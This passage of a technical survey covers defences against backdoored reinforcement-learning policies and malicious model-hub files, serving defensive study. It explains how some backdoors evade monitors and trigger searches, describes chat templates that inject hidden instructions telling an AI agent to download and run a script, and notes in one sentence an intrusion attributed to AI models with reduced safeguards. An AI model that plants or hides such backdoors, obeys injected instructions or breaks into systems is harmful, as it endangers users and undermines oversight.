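Filtering can also lower a policy's score when no trigger is present. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the projection cut the trigger-free score from 445 to 212 in Breakout and from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders. Chen and colleagues found only a small loss in shortened games of Pong and Breakout. But their table lists identical scores and margins of error for the projection with and without the trigger, so one set may be a copy of the other.

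Nobody appears to have tested a filter against InfrectroRL. It might work well, since the switch responds only to nearly exact pixel values and a slight distortion could turn it off. The attacker could counter this by making the switch respond to a wider range of pixel values.

### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) try to remove the backdoor from the policy itself. Both first use unusual rewards to help reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tune the policy so that it stops responding to that trigger. BIRD also uses the value network, which a supplier may not provide, and suppresses neurons that seem to be involved in the backdoor. SHINE works from complete recorded episodes.

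To remove a backdoor with BIRD or SHINE, the user needs the policy's weights and some computing power. On Yu and colleagues' machine, BIRD took 12 minutes to reconstruct the trigger and 1.1 hours to fine-tune an Atari policy. SHINE took 4.8 hours and just under 2 hours for the same two steps.

In the paper that introduced InfrectroRL, Vyas and colleagues ran both defences on policies backdoored by TrojDRL and by InfrectroRL. The table gives the average scores after each defence. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

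| Game | BIRD on TrojDRL | BIRD on InfrectroRL | SHINE on TrojDRL | SHINE on InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 330 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 | 545 | 190 |

The TrojDRL policies played Pong almost perfectly again, while the InfrectroRL policies still lost nearly every point. A normal policy scores about 600 in Space Invaders. The InfrectroRL policies kept part of their ability in that game, and one episode under BIRD reached 620.

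Vyas and colleagues explain the failure only briefly, saying that existing defences look for triggers in the observations and assume that the attacker poisoned the training. The design of the two attacks suggests a fuller explanation. TrojDRL trains its backdoor through rewards, so the value network learns to assign unusually high values to triggered states, and patches that resemble the trigger probably have some effect too. A search can use these signs to move towards the trigger. InfrectroRL plants its backdoor after training, without rewards, so the value network contains no sign of it. Its switch also outputs zero for almost every patch, so a search that works by small improvements has nothing to guide it until it is already very close to the trigger.

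If the trigger search in BIRD or SHINE returns the wrong pattern, fine-tuning on that pattern doesn't activate the real backdoor and so leaves it unchanged. When a backdoor survives, the published scores don't show whether the search or the fine-tuning failed. Giving either method the true trigger and then fine-tuning would show which step failed.

These defences are also less effective against attacks with ordinary-looking rewards. Yu and colleagues measured the share of lost performance that a defence recovers, where 1 means full recovery. BIRD's score fell from 0.88 against standard attacks to 0.64 against an attack that, like Q-Incept, kept its rewards within limits. SHINE's score fell from 1.07 to 0.72.

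Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published performance, even after using its official code for Atari and exchanging several emails with its first author. Two other groups, Vyas and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, got good results with SHINE against TrojDRL, so the difficulty may lie in the settings.

### Searching for an opponent's trigger moves

Some backdoors are triggered by a series of opponent moves, so there is no image patch to reconstruct. For these, *PolicyCleanse* trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect policy's, so that the opponent learns moves that make the policy fail. The user then retrains the policy on a mixture of normal games and games with those moves.

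Plan2Cleanse, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, the kind of planning that chess and Go programs use. The user needs a simulator and the ability to query the policy, but not its weights. Each node of the tree is a game state, and each branch is a possible opponent move. The search looks for the sequence of moves with the highest

Q = E[−r₁ − γr₂ − γ²r₃ − …]

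where r is the suspect's reward, so a high Q means that the suspect does badly. Robot movements are continuous, so the search cannot try every move. It sometimes picks one at random and otherwise picks one close to the most damaging move found so far. Finally, it replays promising sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

The researchers used the BackdooRL method to train ten backdoored policies for each task. With this method, anyone who controls the opponent can show the trigger. They also tested a simulated phone network, where the trigger comes from a malicious phone. The table shows the share of 500 searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

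| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, two-legged robots | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Race, four-legged robots | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds readily | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Phone network, responds sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Phone network, responds rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The four-legged race is weak evidence for either method, since random moves worked more than half the time. The last row is the most useful to a defender, because a careful attacker would want a backdoor that is rarely triggered by accident.

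A search like this could flag an ordinary weakness as a backdoor, because a good opponent can make a clean policy lose. Chen and colleagues ran the full procedure on clean policies and found no triggers in any environment. In backdoored policies, the search found sequences that resembled the planted triggers but did not match them exactly. In the two-legged race, the average distance from the planted trigger was 2.5 for these sequences and 3.7 for moves from clean games.

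Once the policy is in use, Plan2Cleanse compares each opponent move with the dangerous ones it has found. If a move resembles one of them, Plan2Cleanse simulates several alternatives to the policy's action a few steps ahead and takes the best. In the two-legged race, this raised the win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean policy's 47.0%, while PolicyCleanse reached 39.7%. In the four-legged race, PolicyCleanse did better, reaching 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

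Each intervention takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the races and 50 in the phone network. Those 50 steps take about 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for a phone network, but a robot would need a simulator that can run 2,000 steps before its next movement.

For Atari, Chen and colleagues use a different search. They divide the screen into 49 cells, paint over one cell at a time, and note whether the policy changes its action. If the action changes for exactly one cell, that cell gets a vote. With a checkerboard trigger, 60 of 64 votes went to the correct cell. In shortened Pong games, where 1 is a perfect score, the defence raised the policy's score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.95.

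This version can only locate a trigger that is already on the screen, and in the test the trigger appeared in 10% of the frames. A firm that checked a downloaded policy in a game where the trigger never appears would not find it.

### Watching the neurons

A user who cannot find the trigger can still watch for signs that it has appeared. Vyas and colleagues (2024) did this by monitoring the activations, or outputs, of a policy's neurons in Ashcraft and Karra's lava world, where anyone who can arrange the lava can show the trigger.

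One detector records the normal range of 64 neurons, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, while the backdoored policy runs for 10,000 episodes without the trigger. It then raises an alarm when too many neurons leave their range. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it. It requires the policy's weights and runs without the trigger, but very little computation.

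These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried nine sets of ranges with 80 alarm thresholds each and reported the best combination, which they could identify only because they had episodes with the trigger. A real user would have to choose the threshold without such episodes.

After InfrectroRL evaded the other defences, Vyas and colleagues recommended activation analysis as a promising direction, but they did not test it on the attack. InfrectroRL's switch should be easy to see, since a neuron that has output zero for 10,000 episodes suddenly becomes active. But the switch uses only one neuron in each layer, so a detector that counts unusual neurons might miss it. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a long-inactive neuron activates would suit this attack better.

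### BehaviorGuard: drift in the action probabilities

BehaviorGuard monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions, so it doesn't need the weights. Yu and colleagues measure how far these probabilities are from normal with a drift score:

D = ½ Σ [(p_k − μ_k)/σ_k]²

Here p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. (The paper adds a tiny constant to σ_k to avoid dividing by zero.)

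Suppose a robot can turn left or right. In clean runs, the probability of turning left averages 0.7 and the probability of turning right averages 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a step where the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, both are one standard deviation from average, so D = ½(1 + 1) = 1. If a trigger changes them to 0.01 and 0.99, both are 6.9 standard deviations from average, so D = ½(47.6 + 47.6) = 47.6.

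The score works less well when the policy is nearly certain at every step. Suppose the robot gives left a probability of 0.99 on half the steps and 0.01 on the other half. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every normal step scores 1. A step where a trigger makes the robot turn right with a probability of 0.99 also scores 1. The scores match because the formula compares each step with the average over whole runs, not with what the policy should do in that state.

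BehaviorGuard evaluates a whole run by combining the average drift with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. In multi-agent games, it also tracks how abruptly the drift changes.

To block a backdoor, the defense waits until five steps in a row have high drift scores, then replaces the policy's action with a reference action half of the time. The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the other games. In the Atari games, someone must write a patch into the image to show the trigger, whereas in the other games the opponent can show it.

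| Task | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

The defence recovered all or nearly all of the lost performance in every row. It barely reduced performance when no trigger was present, and added only about 18% to the running time. It also recovered all the lost performance under the attack with limited rewards that had weakened BIRD and SHINE.

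These results are surprising because BehaviorGuard's reference actions depend only on the time step. At step 412, for example, it suggests the action that clean runs took most often at step 412, regardless of what the screen shows now. This could work in a game that always starts and develops in much the same way, but the suggestion would be nearly meaningless for a warehouse robot that takes a different route each day.

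The five-step delay is also too long for some tasks, which leave no time to recover from five bad moves. Isolated triggers like BadRL's would never produce five unusual steps in a row, but Yu and colleagues did not test BadRL.

### Where would the clean statistics come from?

Yu and colleagues assume that the user has only the finished policy and can't retrain it, but can get clean averages and reference actions from a few offline runs or old logs.

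The user could record how the downloaded policy behaves where the trigger is unlikely to appear. If the trigger appeared later, the change in behaviour would stand out against this baseline. But the baseline can't show beforehand whether the policy has a backdoor, because it comes from the same policy. That check requires a clean policy for the same task, and a user who had one would probably use it instead. Another supplier's policy is a poor substitute, because two clean policies can play the same game in different styles.

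Yu and colleagues argue that backdoored policies behave differently even when no trigger is present, because a policy must shift its action probabilities to respond reliably to a trigger. They show such shifts for three kinds of TrojDRL attack in Breakout and two BackdooRL attacks in Sumo. The drift scores were more spread out than normal in Breakout and less spread out in Sumo, so the user would need to know which change to expect.

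A backdoor need not shift a policy's action probabilities in ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues proved for SleeperNets that an optimal policy for the poisoned task is also optimal for the clean task in those states, so any shift comes from imperfect training. There is even less reason to expect a shift when the attacker edits the weights directly. With InfrectroRL, the policy loses the use of only a few neurons on ordinary screens, and if the attacker chose idle ones, the action probabilities would not change at all.

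When the trigger appears, InfrectroRL makes the target action almost certain. BehaviorGuard might well detect this, but Yu and colleagues did not test it on policies with edited weights.

### PolicyGuard: how unfamiliar is this step?

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) checks each step as it happens, using the state and action together. It doesn't need the policy's weights or action probabilities. The user first records 20,000 episodes of the suspect policy in a clean environment and fits a Gaussian process to them. This statistical model gives each prediction a variance, a measure of uncertainty that grows as the input becomes less like the training data.

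In the simplest case, with one reference point from the clean data, the variance at distance d from that point is

variance = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of 0.1ℓ the variance is 0.01, and at 2ℓ it is 0.98. PolicyGuard uses many reference points and an extra term for the uncertainty in its own fit. It also measures distance after a neural network has summarised the episode so far, so the same action can be familiar in one situation and strange in another.

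The model works only on complete episodes, but a guard has to decide before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore attach the endings of recorded clean episodes to the current one, calculate the variance for each version, and average the middle half of these variances. PolicyGuard raises an alarm if that average is high.

The PolicyGuard experiments measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 against patches in three Atari games and 0.859 against opponent moves in four robot contests. The test used only the first four steps after each trigger, when there is still time to intervene. STRIP, an older defence for image classifiers, scored higher against patches (0.900), but it needs the policy's action probabilities.

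Guo and Huang also built backdoors without any training, by adding an "if" statement that switches to a second, harmful policy when the trigger appears. Against these backdoors, STRIP and PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing. PolicyGuard scored 0.868 when the trigger was a patch and 0.878 when it was an opponent's move, and SHINE scored 0.826 and 0.810. These results give some hope that PolicyGuard and SHINE would also work on edited weights, which also contain a separate switch, but Guo and Huang did not test them on InfrectroRL.

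They prove that triggered steps will have higher uncertainty on average than normal ones, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie further from every reference point. Whether they do is most of what a user would want to know, and a natural trigger followed by a common action might break the assumption.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | Weights | Clean runs | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
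| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | No | Yes | Control of the policy's input |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | The value network and retraining |
| SHINE | Yes | Disputed | Complete episodes and retraining |
| PolicyCleanse | Yes | Disputed | An environment with an opponent, and retraining |
| Neuron monitoring | Yes | Yes | A safe response to alarms |
| BehaviorGuard | No | Yes | Action probabilities and reference actions |
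| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | A fast simulator |
| PolicyGuard | No | Yes | A safe response to alarms |

Chen and colleagues list SHINE and PolicyCleanse as needing no clean data, but Guo and Huang write that both assume a clean environment.

The warehouse firm could probably meet most of these requirements for a small policy downloaded as a file. If it could reach the policy only through a supplier's online service, it would not have the weights and might not have the action probabilities. It could still use PolicyGuard and Plan2Cleanse, and it could also use the projection if it were able to filter what it sent to the service.

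### False alarms

PolicyGuard's false alarm rate is a serious practical problem. Against the Q-Incept attack, it detected 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong and 79.6% in Breakout, but wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps in both. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would get a false alarm about once a second. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. An operator could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but that would leave the backdoor active for longer.

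The neuron monitor's 3% false alarm rate applies to whole episodes, which makes it easier to tolerate, but a robot that makes 1,000 trips a day would still trigger about 30 false alarms. BehaviorGuard's threshold for whole runs is set so that about 5% of clean runs exceed it. In the three robot contests, BehaviorGuard detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%.

The harm an alarm can do depends on the response to it. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, which is reasonable for a slow warehouse robot but much harder in a moving car. Guo and Huang leave the response to the user and suggest a safe default action. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse aisle, but an attacker who knew that every alarm stopped the robot could use the trigger to halt deliveries.

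### Attackers who know the defence

Of the three 2026 defences, only PolicyGuard was tested against an attacker who had planned for it. Guo and Huang gave the attacker access to PolicyGuard's Gaussian process. In two robot contests, the attacker adjusted the harmful actions until they looked as familiar as normal ones, then trained a policy to take them after the trigger. The policy didn't learn the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%. It did at higher rates, but it won fewer ordinary games and its uncertainty rose well above normal.

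That is a good result, but it covers only one attack strategy. The attacker used a random sequence of moves as the trigger and changed only the response. A trigger that already occurs in normal play might have worked better for the attacker.

Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. An attacker could do this by adding a penalty for drift to the training loss, which would be easy for a company that trains the policy itself.

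Chen and colleagues tested backdoors that respond less readily, but not one designed to escape the tree search. They acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. An attacker might also evade it by delaying the damage, since it looked only 10 moves ahead in the two-legged race and 60 in the four-legged one. The search still found nearly all the triggers when the only reward came at the end of the game, so a short delay may not be enough.

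## Malicious files on model hubs, and what signatures and provenance records can prove

The defences described so far mostly examine what a policy does. The warehouse firm can also examine the file it downloaded and find out who made it. The file may run hostile code on the computer that loads it, or its weights may encode a policy with a backdoor. A security program has some chance of recognising hostile code, but backdoored weights are numbers like any other weights and load normally.

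The 2026 incidents described below involved malicious code, or hidden instructions that a model's settings added to the user's request. The investigators reported no backdoor in any model's weights, but they were not looking for one.

### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied the original description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, the script first ran harmless code that looked like a model loader, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords,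 login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could switch malware without changing any file on Hugging Face. A user could inspect the files one day, run the same files the next, and get a different program.

The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Popularity is easy to fake on other sites too. In late November 2026, attackers who had set up 3,501 fake demonstration pages on Hugging Face gave one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

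### The Diffusers flaws

Some models need custom code to run. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to block such code unless the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that a malicious repository could get around this check in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images, video and audio. People install Diffusers almost 200,000 times a day.

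Diffusers checked for custom code early in the download but loaded the code later, without checking again. The two steps used slightly different rules for what counted as custom code, so a file with one particular name could pass the check and still run. The model could work normally afterwards, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything.

An attacker could also change the repository between the check and the rest of the download, a gap of about 0.3 seconds. This would rarely work against one chosen person, but it could work against the users of a popular model. Suppose 10,000 people a day download the model for the first time, spread evenly over the day. An average of 0.035 of them are in the gap at any moment (10,000 × 0.3/86,400). An attacker who controlled the repository and made the change 29 times, undoing it each time, would catch about one person on average.

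Zaban and Shani, who found these flaws, do not describe any attack that used them. Hugging Face fixed them in version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers recommend that users who can't upgrade check a downloaded model for unexpected Python files before loading it.

Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. A user who had reviewed a repository's code and agreed to run it could receive a newer, unreviewed version. The flaw matters for robots because OpenVLA's published loading instructions tell users to turn on `trust_remote_code`. Users can protect themselves by pinning a revision, which means naming the exact version of the repository to download, including its code.

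A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intrusion had modified any public models. If it had, users would have needed a way to check files without relying on Hugging Face.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

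Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day. According to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01, the total had reached 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face took them down.

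All five were in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Whoever controls the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

One account, Mir2k, uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program attached after the end of the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file. The templates were harmless until 26 November, so an earlier review would have found nothing wrong with them. The account then changed them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, it would unpack the hidden program and start it.

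The other account, timdedid, uploaded three models whose template was triggered when the user's message contained "What is". The template then inserted a fake system instruction to make an AI agent download and run a script. This works like a backdoor, except that the hidden rule is in the template rather than the weights. The user activates it by asking an ordinary question, and replacing the template removes it.

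Loading these files did no harm by itself, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out. The user also had to paste the command or let an agent run commands.

### What file scans miss

Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and for data after the end of the weights, but didn't test how any model behaves. Düzgün also published a tool that rebuilds a clean GGUF file with the same weights, so a backdoor like Lazarus, which is made of a few edited neurons, would still be in the cleaned file. A policy that plays Atari games or steers a robot usually has no chat template, so the template check doesn't apply to it.

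Other scanners look for dangerous code. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. That is far more than the five models Düzgün found, but Düzgün counted models that someone had built to attack their users. Protect AI's suspicious issues can include files that are only capable of running code.

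Code scanners can also miss malicious files. Picklescan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, checks files against a list of dangerous functions. The security company ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that could run code but were not on the list. ReversingLabs also found malicious files that Picklescan could not scan properly because they were broken. A broken file can still do harm because the computer carries out its instructions in order and may reach the malicious ones before the broken part.

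Users may also never see the scan results. Hugging Face displays them on its website, but its download functions don't report them to a script, according to the developer of modelvet, a tool that scans models again after download. A firm that downloads its policies automatically would need to add its own check.

### What a policy file contains

A Stable-Baselines3 checkpoint is a zip archive that anyone can open with an ordinary zip program. Stable-Baselines3's *On saving and loading* lists the archive's contents, which include the policy's weights, the state of the optimiser (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights), a file of settings and the software version.

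Some of these parts use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that delete files or download programs. The Python library joblib also uses pickle, and its manual, *Serialization and memory-mapped loading*, warns that loading a file from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted code.

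The settings file in a Stable-Baselines3 archive is mostly plain JSON text. According to an older version of the Stable-Baselines3 manual, the library stores objects that JSON can't represent, such as custom functions, as encoded pickle data in the same file. Hostile code could therefore be in the settings even if the weights are harmless. The library saves the weights with a PyTorch function that also uses pickle by default. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only a limited set of object types, which makes the weights safer to load but doesn't protect the settings file.

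The Stable-Baselines3 documentation tells users to allow pickle loading from the hub only if they can trust the organisation that published the model. Its example code includes the line that allows this, so users who copy the example give permission, perhaps without thinking about it. A cautious user could instead take only the weights from the archive, load them in PyTorch's restricted mode and put them into a network built from the user's own code.

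The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers, with a header that gives their names and sizes. Its loader also rejects any file with extra data at the end, so Mir2k's hiding place would not have worked. Hugging Face's robot library, LeRobot, saves its policies' weights as safetensors and their settings in separate JSON files. But the format can store any weights, including those of a backdoored policy. InfrectroRL's switch, for example, consists only of unusual weights and biases, so a safetensors file could store it.

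### Signing a model, step by step

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Models often consist of several files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which can be used with Sigstore, a free signing service.

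1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short number calculated from the file's contents, 256 bits long in the usual method, SHA-256.
2. The software puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in to an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary signing key.
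4. The software signs the manifest with the key and records the signature in Rekor, a public log.
5. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature, the identity in the certificate and the log entry. It then computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

If even one bit of a file changes, its hash will almost certainly be completely different. Finding an altered file with the same SHA-256 hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. If an attacker downloads a signed policy, adds InfrectroRL's switch and uploads the result under a similar name, the altered weights won't match the signed manifest, and the attacker can't sign a new one as the original publisher.

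The certificate expires soon after signing, which leaves a thief little time to misuse a stolen key. Users can still verify the signature years later, because the log records that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Publishers can also search the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

When checking a signature, the user has to know which identity to expect. The people behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed their files as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. A check would have exposed the fake only if OpenAI had signed the real model and the user had required OpenAI's signature.

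The manifest also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign the weights but not the templates and settings. Signing the whole package prevents the attack, but this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as freely editable.

If a company signs a model only at publication, an employee could alter the weights between training and signing, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, therefore recommends signing the model as soon as it exists and again at publication. It also recommends that users check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it into memory. Neither check would stop an attacker who flips bits in memory while the model is running,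 as FlipVLA assumes.

Even a complete and well-timed signature shows only who signed the bytes and that the bytes have not changed since, not that the training was clean. A company that planted a backdoor with TrojDRL or INFUSE can sign the resulting model, and every signature check will succeed.

### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can check the signatures with a public certificate and free software. The catalogue includes a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on that copy shows that the files came from NVIDIA, but not how Meta trained the model.

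Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tested a system that automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the signer's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the system as a prototype that other hubs could copy. Publishers don't have to do any extra work, but anyone who took over an account could presumably sign models as its owner.

Signing is much rarer on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits, which are changes to a repository that carry the author's signature, in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page advises users to rely on signed commits and to load models from people they trust. The newer OpenSSF signatures are "essentially unadopted" on the site, according to modelvet's developer, who gives no count.

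Hubs could probably get publishers to sign more models and to sign them better. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared Hugging Face with three registries for other software, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that good tools improved their quality. It also found that publishers who started signing tended to continue.

### Build records and bills of materials

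A signature can also cover statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes between the claim that a model has a certain hash and the claim that someone made it from certain inputs by a certain process. A publisher can also sign claims about the model's properties, such as a test score. In each case, the user has to decide whether to believe the signer.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how someone built software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the system that built the software and lists the build instructions, the settings and the hashes of the components used. For the warehouse robot, the record could cover the training code, library, simulator, starting checkpoint and any practice opponents.

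A build record would help against Daze. If a downloaded robot model came with one, the firm could compare the simulator's hash in the record with the hash of the official version. The same comparison could expose a doctored copy of a training library, as in TrojanentRL, but it would not help if the official version was malicious from the start.

A provenance record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. An automatic build service that the developers can't alter is more reliable than a form they fill in themselves. A training company that secretly changed the rewards could leave that out of its own record. CoSAI argues that a signed false claim can at least be traced to the company that signed it, so customers can stop trusting that company once they discover the lie.

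A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX, a standard format for these lists, has a version for machine learning. A bill of materials doesn't show that any component is safe, but it helps a firm trace the products affected by a bad one. If researchers found a backdoor in version 2.3 of a training library, a firm with these records could find every policy it had trained with that version. Without the records, it might have to test or retrain all its policies.

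Provenance records are less developed for models than for ordinary software. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described training data sources and hardware details as future additions to the OpenSSF format. A draft standard for recording a model's life cycle allows for small numerical errors in each layer. Liu and Tsai (2026) warn in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a small, targeted edit could pass a check that tolerates such errors.

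### Repeating the work to check it

A build record is more convincing if an outsider can follow it and get exactly the same file. This already works well for ordinary software. In continuous tests of Debian, a version of Linux, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages byte for byte.

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders can do the same for quantization, a much simpler step than training. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller computer. A volunteer often does this and publishes the result, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover the file people run.

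A study of 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. This was partly inevitable, because the GGUF format has no field for the compiler and hardware, and none of the repositories' descriptions gave those details either. The researchers tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

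One of the missing settings controls rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.23 − 1.23 = 0. If it combines the two operations and rounds only at the end, it gets 1.2321 − 1.23 = 0.0021. Both methods are legitimate, and compilers differ in which one they use. Liu and Tsai found one setting that gave matching results on all the computers they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

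Without exact agreement, a checker has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, which would be 14 million in a model with 7 billion, could pass as ordinary rounding differences. The FlipVLA attack planted its backdoor in a model of about that size by flipping only 68 bits. Liu and Tsai also found that a targeted edit could escape their statistical test, so they recommend accepting only exact matches.

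Reinforcement learning runs are harder to repeat exactly. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and parallel simulators may finish in a different order. A tiny difference can change one action, which changes the next state and the training data that follows. Even if a developer removed this variation, a full check would cost as much as the original training, and a firm that could afford it might prefer to train its own policy.

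Proof-of-learning schemes try to reduce the computation needed to verify a training run. The trainer saves many intermediate checkpoints, and the checker repeats only some of the stretches between them. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the checker repeats 50 at random, using 5% of the original computation. TrojDRL's strong attacker poisons steps at regular intervals, so every stretch would contain some poisoned steps. An attacker who confined the poisoning to ten stretches would have about a 60% chance that none of them were repeated. The checker also has to tolerate some numerical differences between the original and repeated training, which could hide a very low poisoning rate like BadRL's.

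Another approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The customer would not need to repeat the training but would have to trust the hardware's maker.

Both approaches can reveal that a trainer lied about the inputs or the process, but neither shows that the stated inputs were safe. If the firm repeats a Daze run with the same malicious simulator, it gets the same backdoor, and the exact match makes the policy look trustworthy. Liu and Tsai describe the same limit for quantization, where rounding malicious weights without tampering still reproduces the malicious model.

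### Ownership marks in robot models

Developers can also hide a mark in a model to prove later that a copy is theirs. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA, a method that does this with a harmless backdoor. GuardVLA hides a short secret message in the model's training images as faint changes to the pixels. The model picks up traces of the message while learning its normal task from these images.

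To check a suspect model for the mark, the owner temporarily replaces the projector that passes image features to the language model with a special one, and the part that produces movements with a classifier. The classifier gives the probability that the model carries the mark. Because the movement part is disconnected, the check can't make the robot do anything dangerous.

The owner trains the two replacement parts on the marked model, a clean model and a third model trained with other messages. Part of the training loss is

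L = max(0, d(clean, other) − d(clean, marked) + α)

where d is the distance between the image features that the projector produces for two models, and α is a margin, 0.5 in the experiments. If the clean model is 0.2 from the model with other messages and 0.4 from the marked one, the loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training continues to separate them. Once the distance to the marked model reaches 0.7, the loss is zero. The third model is there so that the classifier learns to recognise the owner's message and not just any hidden message.

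Sun and colleagues tested GuardVLA on three robot models, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and report that its mark was still detectable after further adaptation. This fits the INFUSE results, in which a hidden response to a blue mug also survived fine-tuning.

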